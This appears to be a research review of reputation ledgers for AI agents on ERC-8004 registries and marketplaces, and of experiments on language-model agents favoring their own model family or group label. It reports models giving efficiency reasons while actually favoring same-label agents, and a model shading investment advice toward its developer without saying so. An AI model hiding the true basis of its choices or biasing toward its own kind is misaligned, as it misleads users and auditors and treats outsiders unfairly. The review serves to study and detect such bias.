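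The test with separate ledgers and hidden labels, described earlier for people, could also be run on copies of one model. A single judge model could write both ledgers from separately worded reports. If the judge behaved like Llama 3.3 70B and the agents like discriminators, the bias would nearly reach its final level of 0.06 after about ten acts per agent. Detecting it would take about 185 requests from members and 185 from outsiders. With a judge like Claude 3.5 Haiku, the predicted bias is so small that the test would need more than 100,000 requests from each group.

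## How closely do today's agent ledgers match the model?

Several public ledgers for AI agents are already in use, and they divide records by blockchain or marketplace much as the model divides them by group. But most of them score agents in a way that resembles image scoring, which produces no favoritism in Nakamura and Masuda's model. If agents that use these ledgers favor their own platform, the more likely reason is that they find no record for most outsiders.

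### The ERC-8004 registries

The best-studied agent ledgers follow ERC-8004, a draft standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains that De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis set out in *ERC-8004* (2025). It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and a few days later on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. The specification, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, calls for one set of three registries on each chain:

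- The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token, which points to a file describing the agent and its services.
- The reputation registry stores clients' ratings. Each rating is a number with up to two labels for what it measures.
- The validation registry holds independent checks of an agent's work.

An agent that works on several chains gets a new identity number on each one. Its file can list the other numbers, but nothing in the standard verifies them. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for linking the registries, describes its author's own agent, which runs on three chains. The agent has three identities and three scores, and no chain holds proof that they belong to the same agent.

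Software that looks up an agent in the reputation registry specifies which clients and labels to count, and the registry returns the average of the matching ratings, so there is no official score.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the three chains up to 13 May 2026. They found no working validation registry on any chain. The table shows what the other two registries contained.

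| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no rating once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
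| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the 173,473 registrations are placeholders. Only about 12,000 agents have a valid file that lists a service.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts received their first funds from the same source. Unrelated customers of one exchange could also share a funder, so this doesn't prove fraud, but some of the flagged groups appear automated. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with a common funder wrote about three quarters of all ratings, and most of those ratings were scores of 70.

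On each chain, at least 98.7% of ratings include no link to a payment or task as evidence. Scales also vary, so an average can mix percentages with revenue in dollars. And because the registry accepts numbers of almost any size, a single rating can move an average to almost any value. To shift an agent with n ratings from an average of m to a target τ, an attacker submits (n + 1)τ − nm. The most-rated agent has 1,552 ratings that average 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

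This would cost the attacker a few cents at most. On Base, agents that had received payments had typically earned $0.70, 259 times the cost of a fake rating there.

Activity is also very uneven. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains by 3 August 2026. Base had 10.5% of the identities but 79.5% of the ratings, while BNB Smart Chain had 61.6% of the identities and 2.2% of the ratings. (The two studies' counts for individual chains don't always agree, but both give Base about 79% of ratings.)

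Agents rarely rate one another. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (OB-David) found that ordinary accounts wrote most of the ratings on Ethereum up to June 2026, and that 95% of agents there had no recorded client. A few accounts can write most of the ratings. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) traced 645 of the 980 ratings among the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum to a single account.

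These registries are therefore a poor place to test the model. Members' and outsiders' scores might differ only because the owners of one group's agents posted more fake ratings.

### Ledgers run by marketplaces and scoring services

Some marketplaces keep their own records. Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP) holds a client's payment in escrow until the work is done, and an evaluator may check the work before the payment is released. According to Forkast's *The Machine as Buyer*, the marketplace writes each completed job and each evaluator's verdict to a blockchain, where anyone can read them. Forkast warns that the record is reliable only if the evaluators are honest, and that a $1 million monthly incentive program makes it profitable to fake jobs.

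Maiat Protocol's *API Reference* describes a free score from 0 to 100 for agents on this marketplace. The score combines an agent's completion rate, payment rate, number of jobs and account age. Abba Baba's *Agent Trust Score* documents another marketplace's own score. Every new agent there starts at zero and can take only jobs below a certain value until its score rises.

Other services combine several records. HOL's *Agent Profile TrustLayer Scoring* lists a service that rates agents on six blockchains. HOL's own *AgentScore* is a weighted average of marketplace reviews, job records, availability and an outside credibility rating. *TAP*'s contracts merge an agent's ratings from different chains after the agent proves it controls each identity. *ATEP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a portable record of an agent's work that any marketplace could read, but it is still a draft.

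Leaving out the draft, that makes seven ledgers or scores. Anyone can read most of them, but only three (TrustLayer, HOL and *TAP*) combine records from several sources. Those three are shared ledgers in the model's sense only if agents on different platforms act on them, and whether they do is unknown. The seven are not a complete list, and payment companies and AI developers may keep private records that work differently.

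### Are the ledgers separate?

An agent on Base can read Ethereum's ratings, but it's hard to find which entry there belongs to a given agent. Only 629 agents, or 0.4% of those in Xiong and colleagues' data, list identities on two or more main networks.

The scores on the two chains were uncorrelated for the 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and for 28 agents rated on both Ethereum and Base. Stern judging would also remove all agreement between two ledgers, but it isn't needed to explain these scores. In the model, every group's observer sees the same acts, whereas here different clients rated different jobs, often on different scales, and many of the ratings were probably fake.

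The model also assumes that every ledger has an entry for everyone. On today's registries, most outsiders have none, which can create favoritism under any assessment rule. Suppose agents help rated partners with probability g and unrated ones with probability k. If a share s of members have an entry, almost no outsiders do, and everyone behaves equally well, then

ρ ≈ s(g − k).

On Base, 56% of registered agents have a rating, compared with only 5% on Ethereum. If agents helped 95% of rated partners and 50% of unrated ones, ρ would be about 0.25 on Base and 0.02 on Ethereum. Ignoring flagged reviewers would leave 7% of Base's agents with a rating and lower its ρ to about 0.03.

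The values of g and k are illustrative, and even the sign of the gap is uncertain. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, language models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Agents that trusted unrated partners more than rated ones would favor outsiders.

Agents can also create separate ledgers out of shared data. Under Ethereum's specification, readers are meant to count only reviews from reviewers they trust, because unfiltered averages are easy to fake. If platform A's agents trust one set of reviewers and platform B's agents trust another, the two groups will get different scores from the same registry.

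Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, take this idea further. They work with payments made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay automatically for things like data or computing. Their data cover 66 million payments over 157 days. To rate a seller that a buyer hasn't used before, their method takes three steps:

1. It lists the sellers that the buyer already pays.
2. It finds other buyers who pay those same sellers.
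3. It measures how much those other buyers pay the new seller, with limits that depend on how much they spend at the sellers they have in common.

Fake buyers can enter this calculation only by spending real money at sellers the buyer already uses. With the best version, an attacker would have to spend $8,259, a fifth of what the 813 buyers tested had spent, to reach the top of the list for all of them. Counting shared customers predicts buyers' next choices about equally well, but would let an attacker do the same for $358.

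With this protection, the same seller can have a different score for every buyer. If agents on one platform mostly use the same sellers, the scores they see will be similar to each other but different from those seen on other platforms. One public payment record would then work like several group ledgers. Defenses against fake ratings may therefore increase the separation between groups, even as they make each score more reliable.

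### Which rule do the ledgers apply?

Clients usually rate an agent only on its work. An agent that does a good job for a client with a bad record can still get full marks, as it would under image scoring. Maiat's score doesn't take into account the standing of an agent's partners either. Neither does *SwarmScore V1*, which combines success rates with the number of jobs and is an individual's IETF draft rather than an adopted standard. For ledgers like these, the model predicts no favoritism from separate records.

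Image scoring treats every refusal as bad, but scores based on accepted jobs may leave out refusals altogether, because an agent that turns a client away has no job to complete. Agents therefore aren't punished for justified refusals, but an agent could also turn away every outsider and keep a perfect score. Such a ledger would neither cause favoritism nor discourage it.

This could change if scores came to depend on the raters' own standing. Suppose a ledger ignores ratings from clients it lists as bad and keeps the provider's old entry. With two ledgers and rare errors, the share of bad away entries is then the same as under simple standing, so the bias is again about 0.017 at the earlier settings. The shares match because a discriminator's entry is nearly always good already, so keeping it has almost the same effect as marking it good.

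A ledger would move toward stern judging if it lowered an agent's score for serving badly rated clients. Fraud screening might do this by penalizing agents that trade with suspected fake accounts. The full bias would appear only if the ledger also excused agents for refusing to serve badly rated clients, and applied both parts of the rule almost without exception.

Most of these ledgers also keep a long history, while the model keeps only the latest verdict, so starting scores matter more. Suppose two ledgers use stern judging and donors help anyone whose average is above 90 out of 100. If both ledgers start with high scores for everyone, an occasional mistake barely changes a long average, so donors keep helping everyone and no favoritism develops. But if each ledger starts with high scores for its own members and low scores for outsiders, donors refuse all outsiders. Each refusal is recorded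 as good in the donor's own ledger and bad in the other, so the gap persists and ρ stays at 1. Long averages could therefore prevent the slow drift that the model predicts, or preserve a division that already exists.

### Shared mistakes and fake ratings

Two marketplaces may make many of the same mistakes if their evaluators use the same language model, whereas the reputation model assumes that their mistakes are independent.

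Suppose each observer still errs once in a hundred verdicts, but 80% of those errors occur in both ledgers. The chance that only one observer errs then falls from about 0.02 to 0.004. The next table shows the results of using these error rates in the two-ledger recursion, for ledgers that start in agreement, and in the formula for simple standing with θ = 0.6.

| Share of errors made in both ledgers | Stern judging: acts per agent to reach half the final bias | Stern judging: final ρ | Simple standing: ρ |
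|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 0.49 | 0.017 |
| 80% | 86 | 0.49 | 0.003 |
| All | Never | 0 | 0 |

Under stern judging, the bias takes five times as long to appear when the ledgers use the same judge model, but it ends up just as large unless they share every error. Under simple standing, sharing a judge model permanently lowers the bias.

The 80% is only an example, and the real share would depend on how similarly the two marketplaces describe and log the work.

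On the ERC-8004 registries, fake ratings are a much bigger problem than honest mistakes. Flagged reviewers wrote 41% of scored ratings on Ethereum, 93% on Base and 96% on BNB Smart Chain. Fake ratings are also deliberate, unlike the random errors in the model. If owners post fake praise mainly on the chain where their agents do business, members will score higher there than outsiders, and agents that rely on the scores will favor members.

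Fake ratings can also lower scores. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Fake ratings could therefore increase or reduce favoritism, depending on which agents they promote or attack.

### Replaceable identities

In the model, an agent keeps a bad entry until it next acts as a donor, but on an open registry it can drop the entry by registering again. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as an asset that brings in future work. An agent stays honest if the future income it would lose by cheating, plus the cost of starting over and any fine, exceeds the immediate gain. A good reputation increases the income an agent would lose by cheating, but it also attracts larger jobs, from which the agent could steal more.

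In the donation game, if discriminators trust newcomers, a defector can take a new name each time it refuses to help and still always receive help. It earns b minus the cost of registering, while discriminators earn b − c, so the defector earns more whenever registering costs less than helping.

A platform can guard against defectors who return under new names by distrusting newcomers, as Abba Baba does by starting them at zero. But an honest outsider with years of good work on another platform looks the same as a returning defector. When new identities are easy to create, this therefore reduces cooperation directly and also gives agents a reason to favor partners with a local record.

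Separate identity numbers could also let an agent with a good record on its own chain and a bad one elsewhere abandon only the bad one. Under stern judging, half of honest agents would have reason to do this at any given time. If other agents trusted newcomers, much of the favoritism would disappear, but so would much of the penalty for defecting against outsiders.

An identity can also outlast the agent that earned its reputation. ERC-8004 tokens are transferable, so an owner can sell a good record. (*TAP* prevents this by making its tokens non-transferable.) In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer pointed out that the identity doesn't specify which language model the agent uses. A developer could replace the model overnight and keep the ratings earned with the old one.

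Agents can also lose a record they deserve. Another developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion described companies whose agents pay through a financial custodian. If the custodian signs both the payment and the rating, the history builds up under the custodian's key, and a company that changed custodians would lose its agent's history.

### Help as a paid service

In the donation game, only third parties return help, but in agent markets the client usually pays for it. Ramji and colleagues found a median x402 payment of one cent, and Jin and colleagues found a mean of 5.5 cents on Base.

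Payment gives a provider less reason to refuse outsiders. With c = 1 and b = 3, if the client pays a price of 2, both sides gain 1 from the deal. Turning a client away then costs the provider 1 instead of saving it 1, so the provider has less need for a good reputation to make helping worthwhile.

Providers can still cheat by taking the money and delivering poor work, so reputation matters most when a buyer chooses whom to hire. Favoritism would show up in those choices. Researchers could measure it fairly by comparing how often buyers hire members and outsiders who offer equally good work at the same price.

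Choosing from a list can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in hiring. A donor in the model decides on each request separately, so a bias of 0.017 makes its refusal rate less than two percentage points higher for outsiders than for members. But a buyer that always hires the highest-rated candidate will hire no outsiders if every outsider scores even one point below every member. Buyers in Ramji and colleagues' data chose from an average of 381 candidates, so even a slight disadvantage could matter.

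Every agent in the model gives and receives help equally often, so everyone has a reputation as a donor. Payment also separates these two roles. Jin and colleagues counted 84,314 sellers on Base but only 16,892 buyers. A buyer that never sells has no record as a provider, so a ledger would need to rate buyers separately before it could apply simple standing or stern judging.

Buyers can also return to the same seller, which the usual models rule out. In Ramji and colleagues' data, 51% of buyer-seller pairs had only one payment, and the rest had more. A buyer that has dealt with a seller before can rely less on any ledger, which should weaken favoritism caused by ledgers. However, buyers that stay with familiar sellers also give outsiders fewer chances to prove themselves.

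Finally, looking up a reputation may cost money. HOL's *AgentScore* page advertises a paid trust score for any agent on Virtuals' marketplace. When a purchase costs only a cent, even a small lookup fee may not be worth paying. If agents check fewer records, the ledgers have less influence on whom they favor, but defecting is also less risky.

### Updates, copying and speed

Behavior spreads gradually in evolutionary models, but developers can change many agents at once. The top 1% of owners hold 58.5% of registered agents on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base. Many agents also appear to come from the same templates. Xiong and colleagues found only 14,530 different descriptions among the 98,702 agents with usable ones, and the 50 most common covered 77% of the agents.

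Discriminators may be able to displace defectors only once discriminators are already common. Gradual copying might never make them common. A few large developers could do so in a day, and could end cooperation just as quickly.

The effect on favoritism depends on who decides whether platforms share a ledger. An owner with agents on both platforms loses money whenever those agents refuse each other's requests, so it has a reason to prefer a common ledger. A marketplace might prefer records that agents can't take elsewhere, because these discourage them from leaving. Developers also disagree about whether a single ledger is desirable. One participant in the *ERC-8004* discussion objected that a single registry would force every agent to use one method of finding and identifying others.

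Agents can also choose between platforms. In Kessinger and colleagues' model, this choice often favored stern judging, because its users received more help from other groups than they gave. Today's ledgers seldom use stern judging, so this advantage is still hypothetical for them.

Agents trade so often that their ledgers could diverge within days. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, or about 4.6 per seller per day. If two stern-judging ledgers recorded each sale as one act, with independent errors in 1% of verdicts, the bias would reach half its final level in about four days and a value of 0.48 in about three weeks. If the ledgers shared 80% of their errors, the bias would take about 19 days to reach half its final level.

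But these figures are averages, and many agents are much less active. Of the 136,646 buyers in Ramji and colleagues' 90-day sample, only 3,656 bought anything in the following 30 days. Ratings accumulate far more slowly than payments. After six months, Base had about ten ratings per registered agent, and BNB Smart Chain had one for every 20 agents. In the model, ten acts per agent produce a bias of 0.16, so ledgers that depend on clients' ratings would diverge much more slowly than ledgers that score every payment.

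### Differences from human groups

Agents lack some of the reasons people have for judging outsiders as a group. People in Stewart and Raihani's model use stereotypes to save mental effort, but an agent can look up thousands of individual records without having to memorize them. When a stranger has no record, the agent still needs a shortcut and might judge the stranger by its platform.

People may also favor their own group because, as the theory of bounded generalized reciprocity holds, they expect news of their conduct to stay within it. This expectation would be wrong for agents whose ratings are public. Language models may still have picked up the habit from human writing, which would show in how they respond to group labels.

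Agents can also do things that people can't. One owner can run thousands of them, so apparent strangers on different platforms may have the same interests or even be copies of the same agent. Those copies could rate each other, favor each other or repeat the same mistake in every ledger at once. A person can leave a bad reputation behind by moving to another town, but an agent can also sell a good one to a stranger or return the next day under a new identity.

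## Do AI agents favor others of the same provenance when they can see it?

Language models often treat agents that share their label better than others, but the effect ranges from none to very large. Unlike the agents in Nakamura and Masuda's model, real agents can often see which group others belong to. An identity number on a public registry shows which blockchain an agent uses, and system prompts, agent names or message headers can reveal which model it runs on. Such labels can cause favoritism even where every ledger is accurate, so researchers could wrongly attribute that favoritism to the ledgers.

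### Voting along family lines

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents play two voting games. The agents ran on up to five open-weight model families (Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM). In Leader Election, the group succeeded if at least three quarters of its agents voted for the same leader within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, the agents voted each round on whom to remove. Removing an agent required about two thirds of the votes, and the group succeeded once only a few agents were left. After voting, each agent sent its choice and a short message to two others. All agents had the same goal, and neither game rewarded them for supporting their own family.

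Some groups of agents saw no family labels, some saw every agent's true family, and some saw false families. A setting counted as factional only if agents adopted the votes of same-label agents more often than those of others and the clusters of agents that agreed with one another matched the labels. All 24 settings with true or false labels were factional, and none of the 12 without labels was.

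A score of 0 means the clusters match the labels no better than chance, and 1 means they match perfectly. Groups without labels scored between 0.02 and 0.08. Groups with true labels scored between 0.24 and 0.53 in Leader Election and between 0.55 and 0.76 in Exclusion.

False labels worked nearly as well as true ones. The clusters followed the labels rather than the true model families, except in two small settings where the two partly coincided. Color names such as "teal" and "coral" also split the groups, with a score of 0.95 in one Exclusion setting, so the effect doesn't require any opinion about a developer. The agents would have had trouble noticing a false label. When the researchers asked models which family they belonged to, those without labels were right in only 35% of answers, and those with a false label repeated it in 78%.

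The split made the groups less successful:

| Task | Agents | Success without labels | Success with true labels | Success with false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% | 86% | 96% |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% | 84% | 85% |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
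| Science questions | 9 | 82% | 75% | 72% |
| Science questions | 12 | 72% | 64% | 62% |

True labels lowered average success in the two games from 96% to 81%, not counting Exclusion with 25 agents, which nearly always failed. Labeled groups also needed about 30% more rounds and generated 55% more text. In the last two rows, the agents discussed a difficult science question and elected a leader, whose answer counted as the group's. Labels hurt results there too, even though each question had a correct answer and agents gained nothing by backing their own family.

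Text by a model's own family was slightly more predictable to it than text by other families. But this difference depended on which model actually wrote the text, so it can't explain factions that formed around false labels.

These votes show whom agents side with but not whom they would give something up to help, so they can't be used to estimate the ingroup bias ρ. They may also make agents look more attached to their labels than they are. Nine otherwise identical agents need some way to settle on a candidate, and family name is an obvious one. If each family starts with its own name, the group splits. In Leader Election, the agents also read in their prompt that the leader would speak to humans for the whole group, which may have made the result seem important.

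### Whose wrong answers models accept

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) measured how much labels affect what a model believes. They tested 12 older open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again, along with answers attributed to seven other participants. The researchers had written these answers in advance, and all seven were the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the models switched from their correct answer to the majority's wrong one.

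| Groups | No labels | Majority from model's own group | Majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 13.3% | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 13.3% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 13.3% | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 13.3% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Average with step-by-step reasoning | 6.7% | 8.1% | 5.6% |

The models mostly discounted outsiders and gave their own group only a little extra trust. They followed unlabeled majorities 13.3% of the time, majorities from their own model family 16.4% of the time, and majorities from an outside family 6.9% of the time. The drop for outsiders was statistically significant, but the rise for their own family was significant only when Llama 3.2 3B was excluded, which increased it to 4.4 points. That small model followed unlabeled majorities 41% of the time and labeled ones less often, whatever the label. GPT was always the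 outside family, so the drop might partly reflect how the models respond to GPT, though meaningless color groups produced a larger drop.

Asking the models to reason before answering halved their conformity and removed most of the effect of the labels. A small difference remained only between Blue and Green.

A correct answer from an outsider could make a model more likely to choose the wrong one. When six members of the model's own group were wrong and one outsider was right, the model adopted the wrong answer 21.4% of the time, more often than when all seven members were wrong. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of this effect too.

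*Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with personas, the character descriptions that developers give to agents. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B accepted more wrong answers from agents with personas like their own than from agents with different ones. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored correct answers from dissimilar agents. When the researchers removed the personas and left the opinions unchanged, the bias almost disappeared.

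This matters for ledgers that rely on agents' reports about one another, such as the gossip log in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. If observers more readily believe reports from their own group, two groups could read the same public log and reach different conclusions about the same agent, just as they would if they trusted different reviewers.

### When helping has a cost

Believing another agent costs a model nothing, and neither did generosity in most earlier experiments on groups. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, for example, divided 64 agents into two groups and had them allocate points to others. The agents consistently favored their own group, but they gave up no points of their own. (The favoritism disappeared when the prompt described the other group as human, which fits Soffer and colleagues' finding that models didn't significantly discount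 human majorities.)

Chen tested how agents divide points when giving them away leaves fewer for themselves. Eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, played ten rounds of dividing points. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions. In one version, it divided ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider. In the other, it could also keep points for itself. The table shows favoritism, measured as points given to the member minus points given to the outsider, for eight of the 18 models.

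| Model | Label alone, giving is free | Label alone, giving is costly | Added by ten rounds of history, giving is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| o3 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

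Across the 12 OpenAI models with a clear label effect, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when agents had to give up points of their own to give to others. The version without this tradeoff seems to lead models to role-play. In one test, its prompt produced all-or-nothing splits more than half the time. Deleting the sentence saying the agent would receive nothing either way reduced these to a quarter, and letting the agent keep points eliminated them.

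Real model names can have a much larger effect than arbitrary ones, even when an agent must give something up to help. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five models in realistic workplace tasks, such as sharing a queue for computing time. On average, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated agents from their own family better than others, while Grok 4.3 treated other Grok agents worse.

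Cassel and colleagues swapped the agents' labels in a procurement task to separate the effect of the label from that of the underlying model. Claude Opus 4.8 gave resources 51% of the time to a GPT-5.5 agent labeled as Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time to an Opus 4.8 agent labeled as GPT-5.5. Only the label had a clear effect. This 36-point gap amounts to a ρ of about 0.36, not far below the 0.49 that separate ledgers produce under stern judging. But this was one model in one task. Averaged over all tasks, no model's treatment of its own family and of others differed by more than 13 points.

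Claude seldom gave the label as its reason. It usually said that it shared with agents labeled as Claude because this was efficient, and that it refused others because it had to focus on its own task. It had rated the two models as about equally capable. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports a related bias that Claude models did not disclose. When users asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, the models gave lower probabilities if the user was considering an investment in Anthropic, their own developer, than if the investment was in OpenAI. An auditor who reads only a model's explanations would therefore miss much of this bias, but could detect it by swapping the labels.

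A model may also have a strategic reason to cooperate with its own kind. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. But if two players reason alike, each may expect the other to make the same choice, which makes cooperating look better. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers told nine models how similar their partner was to them. Six always defected at 0% similarity, always cooperated at 100%, and switched somewhere between 60% and 80%. A shared family name may also suggest to agents that they reason alike. If so, it could lead them to help their own family even without a reputation ledger or group loyalty.

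Similarity can also reduce cooperation. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models played a game in which players contribute to a common pool, and some learned that they were playing against themselves. This changed their contributions by up to 4 points, with most models contributing more if they had been prompted to pursue their own gain, but less if prompted to pursue the common good.

### Copying what the group does

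In most of the models that Chen tested, the group's past behavior mattered more than the label. When giving was costly, ten rounds of shared history increased favoritism in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, by about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of them. Some models needed very little history. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra's favoritism was close to its maximum after two rounds. After the ten rounds, agents also favored a newcomer with their own group's label over a newcomer with the other label, although they had never dealt with either.

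To find out what the agents were learning from their history, Chen replaced it with invented histories. In some, each group favored itself. In others, everybody split evenly, or the agent's own group favored the other group. In another, each group favored itself, but the group member the agent had to decide about had been stingy and the outsider had been generous. Giving was costly in all of them. Positive numbers in the table mean that the agent favored its own group.

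| Model | Groups favored themselves | Everybody split evenly | Own group favored the other | Stingy member, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

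Favoritism nearly vanished when agents saw even splits, and all 18 models favored the outsider when they had seen their own group do so. An agent with a fixed preference for its own side wouldn't do this. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behavior they observe.

This also explains the even splits in live play. GPT-6 Astra divided its points equally in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 always did. Because Astra began with even splits, it never saw any favoritism to copy. When it was shown an invented history of favoritism, it gave members of its own group 5.6 points more than outsiders. The gap was 5.0 points when it saw only the other agents' choices from that history and almost zero when it saw only its own, so it was mostly copying others. Astra or Sonnet 5.5 would probably start to favor its own group if it joined a market where other agents already did.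 Opus 5.5 seems more resistant, since it hardly copied favoritism toward its own group, though it did copy generosity toward the other group.

The last column shows the test mentioned earlier, in which most models put the individual's record first. The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave the generous outsider 1.3 to 8.9 points more than the stingy member. The prompt gave the candidates' names without their group labels. When Chen added the labels, mid-sized models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o moved back toward favoring their own group.

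After a live history of dealing with each other, agents often continued to favor members of their own group even when the prompt no longer displayed any labels. Once Chen gave the candidates new names, this favoritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, so the agents had been recognizing individuals. An experiment on separate ledgers would also need to rename the agents, because otherwise favoritism toward familiar partners could look like an effect of the ledgers.

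Agents rarely left their group for a richer one. Eight of the 15 OpenAI models never accepted a free offer to change groups, and six more accepted at most 10% of the time. Kessinger and colleagues' model assumes that agents move to groups that earn more, but language-model agents may not do so unless their owners move them. On 14 of the 15 models, agents that did change groups quickly came to favor strangers from their new group over strangers from their old one.

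The size of these effects depends partly on the prompt's wording. Rewriting the prompt as plain prose removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o. On the nine stronger OpenAI models, the effect persisted under every wording Chen tried.

Label bias can also spread through conversation. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 100 agents that trusted others more after agreeing with them. Some of these agents also treated every message from their own group as more agreeable than it was. Even without this bias, the population could split into two camps unrelated to the labels. When enough agents had a strong enough bias, trust followed the labels, in the extreme case regardless of the agents' opinions. Testing one agent at a time can show that a bias exists, but not which of these outcomes will follow.

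### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from whether agents must give up something of their own to favor their side. Labels have their largest effects when agents give up nothing, as when they cast a vote or hand out somebody else's points. When agents have to give up their own points, an arbitrary label usually shifts only a couple of points in ten.

Claude Opus 4.8's behavior in the procurement task doesn't fit this pattern, perhaps because the labels meant something different. An agent learns nothing about a partner from the label "Blue", but it may infer from "Opus 4.8" that the partner reasons the same way it does. The models also differ, since Opus 5.5, which ignored arbitrary labels in Chen's experiment, is a later version that Cassel and colleagues didn't test. None of these studies used a marketplace or blockchain as the label, although agents on public registries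 are most likely to see labels of that kind. Such a label is probably more informative than "Blue" and less informative than "Opus 4.8", since an agent can infer little from it about how a partner reasons but may learn something about how the partner's platform screens members.

The task affects how much agents favor their own group, because labels have more influence when agents know little else about each other. In the voting games, the candidates had no records or relevant differences. In Chen's last test, each candidate had a history with the agent, and for most models that history outweighed group membership.

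Bias doesn't fall steadily as models get stronger. When giving was costly, the label alone had more effect on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4.1 mini, and history had more effect on GPT-5.6 Terra than on either. Yet three of the newest models split evenly. Strength is more consistently associated with attention to individual records than with lower bias. The voting and conformity experiments used open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters, so their figures may not apply to the strongest current agents.

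Reasoning helps most when a model can check its answer. Soffer and colleagues used only questions that the model had already answered correctly, so thinking again could lead it back to the right answer. A model deciding whom to help or elect has no such answer to find. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini showed strong effects of history in Chen's experiment. Del Giudice and colleagues' agents also wrote long chains of reasoning, some about how to build a coalition for their family.

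### From ledger bias to label bias

None of these experiments combined visible labels with separate ledgers. Two inferences about the combination seem reasonable.

First, agents could mistake the effect of separate ledgers for a group norm. Under stern judging, an agent that watched its own platform's decisions would see members get help about twice as often as outsiders, much as in Chen's invented histories of favoritism. With most models, the agent would probably start favoring members too. It might then refuse strangers from platform B that had a good entry or no entry. The favoritism would then depend on labels, though it began without them, and it could continue after the platforms merged their ledgers, for as long as agents remembered the earlier refusals.

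Stern judging with separate ledgers makes this more likely because it would lead donors to refuse outsiders repeatedly. Chen found that one member's good or bad conduct barely changed how agents treated the rest of the group, but repeated behavior did.

The size of the extra bias depends on how many additional outsiders agents refuse. The earlier example, in which donors turn away one in five of the outsiders that their own ledger lists as good, left out how these refusals change the ledgers. With that effect included, the model gives these results at the usual settings once the ledgers have settled:

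| Cause of favoritism | Members' requests granted | Outsiders' requests granted | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ledgers only | 99% | 50% | 0.49 |
| Label habit only, with one common ledger | 92% | 73% | 0.18 |
| Both | 95% | 37% | 0.58 |

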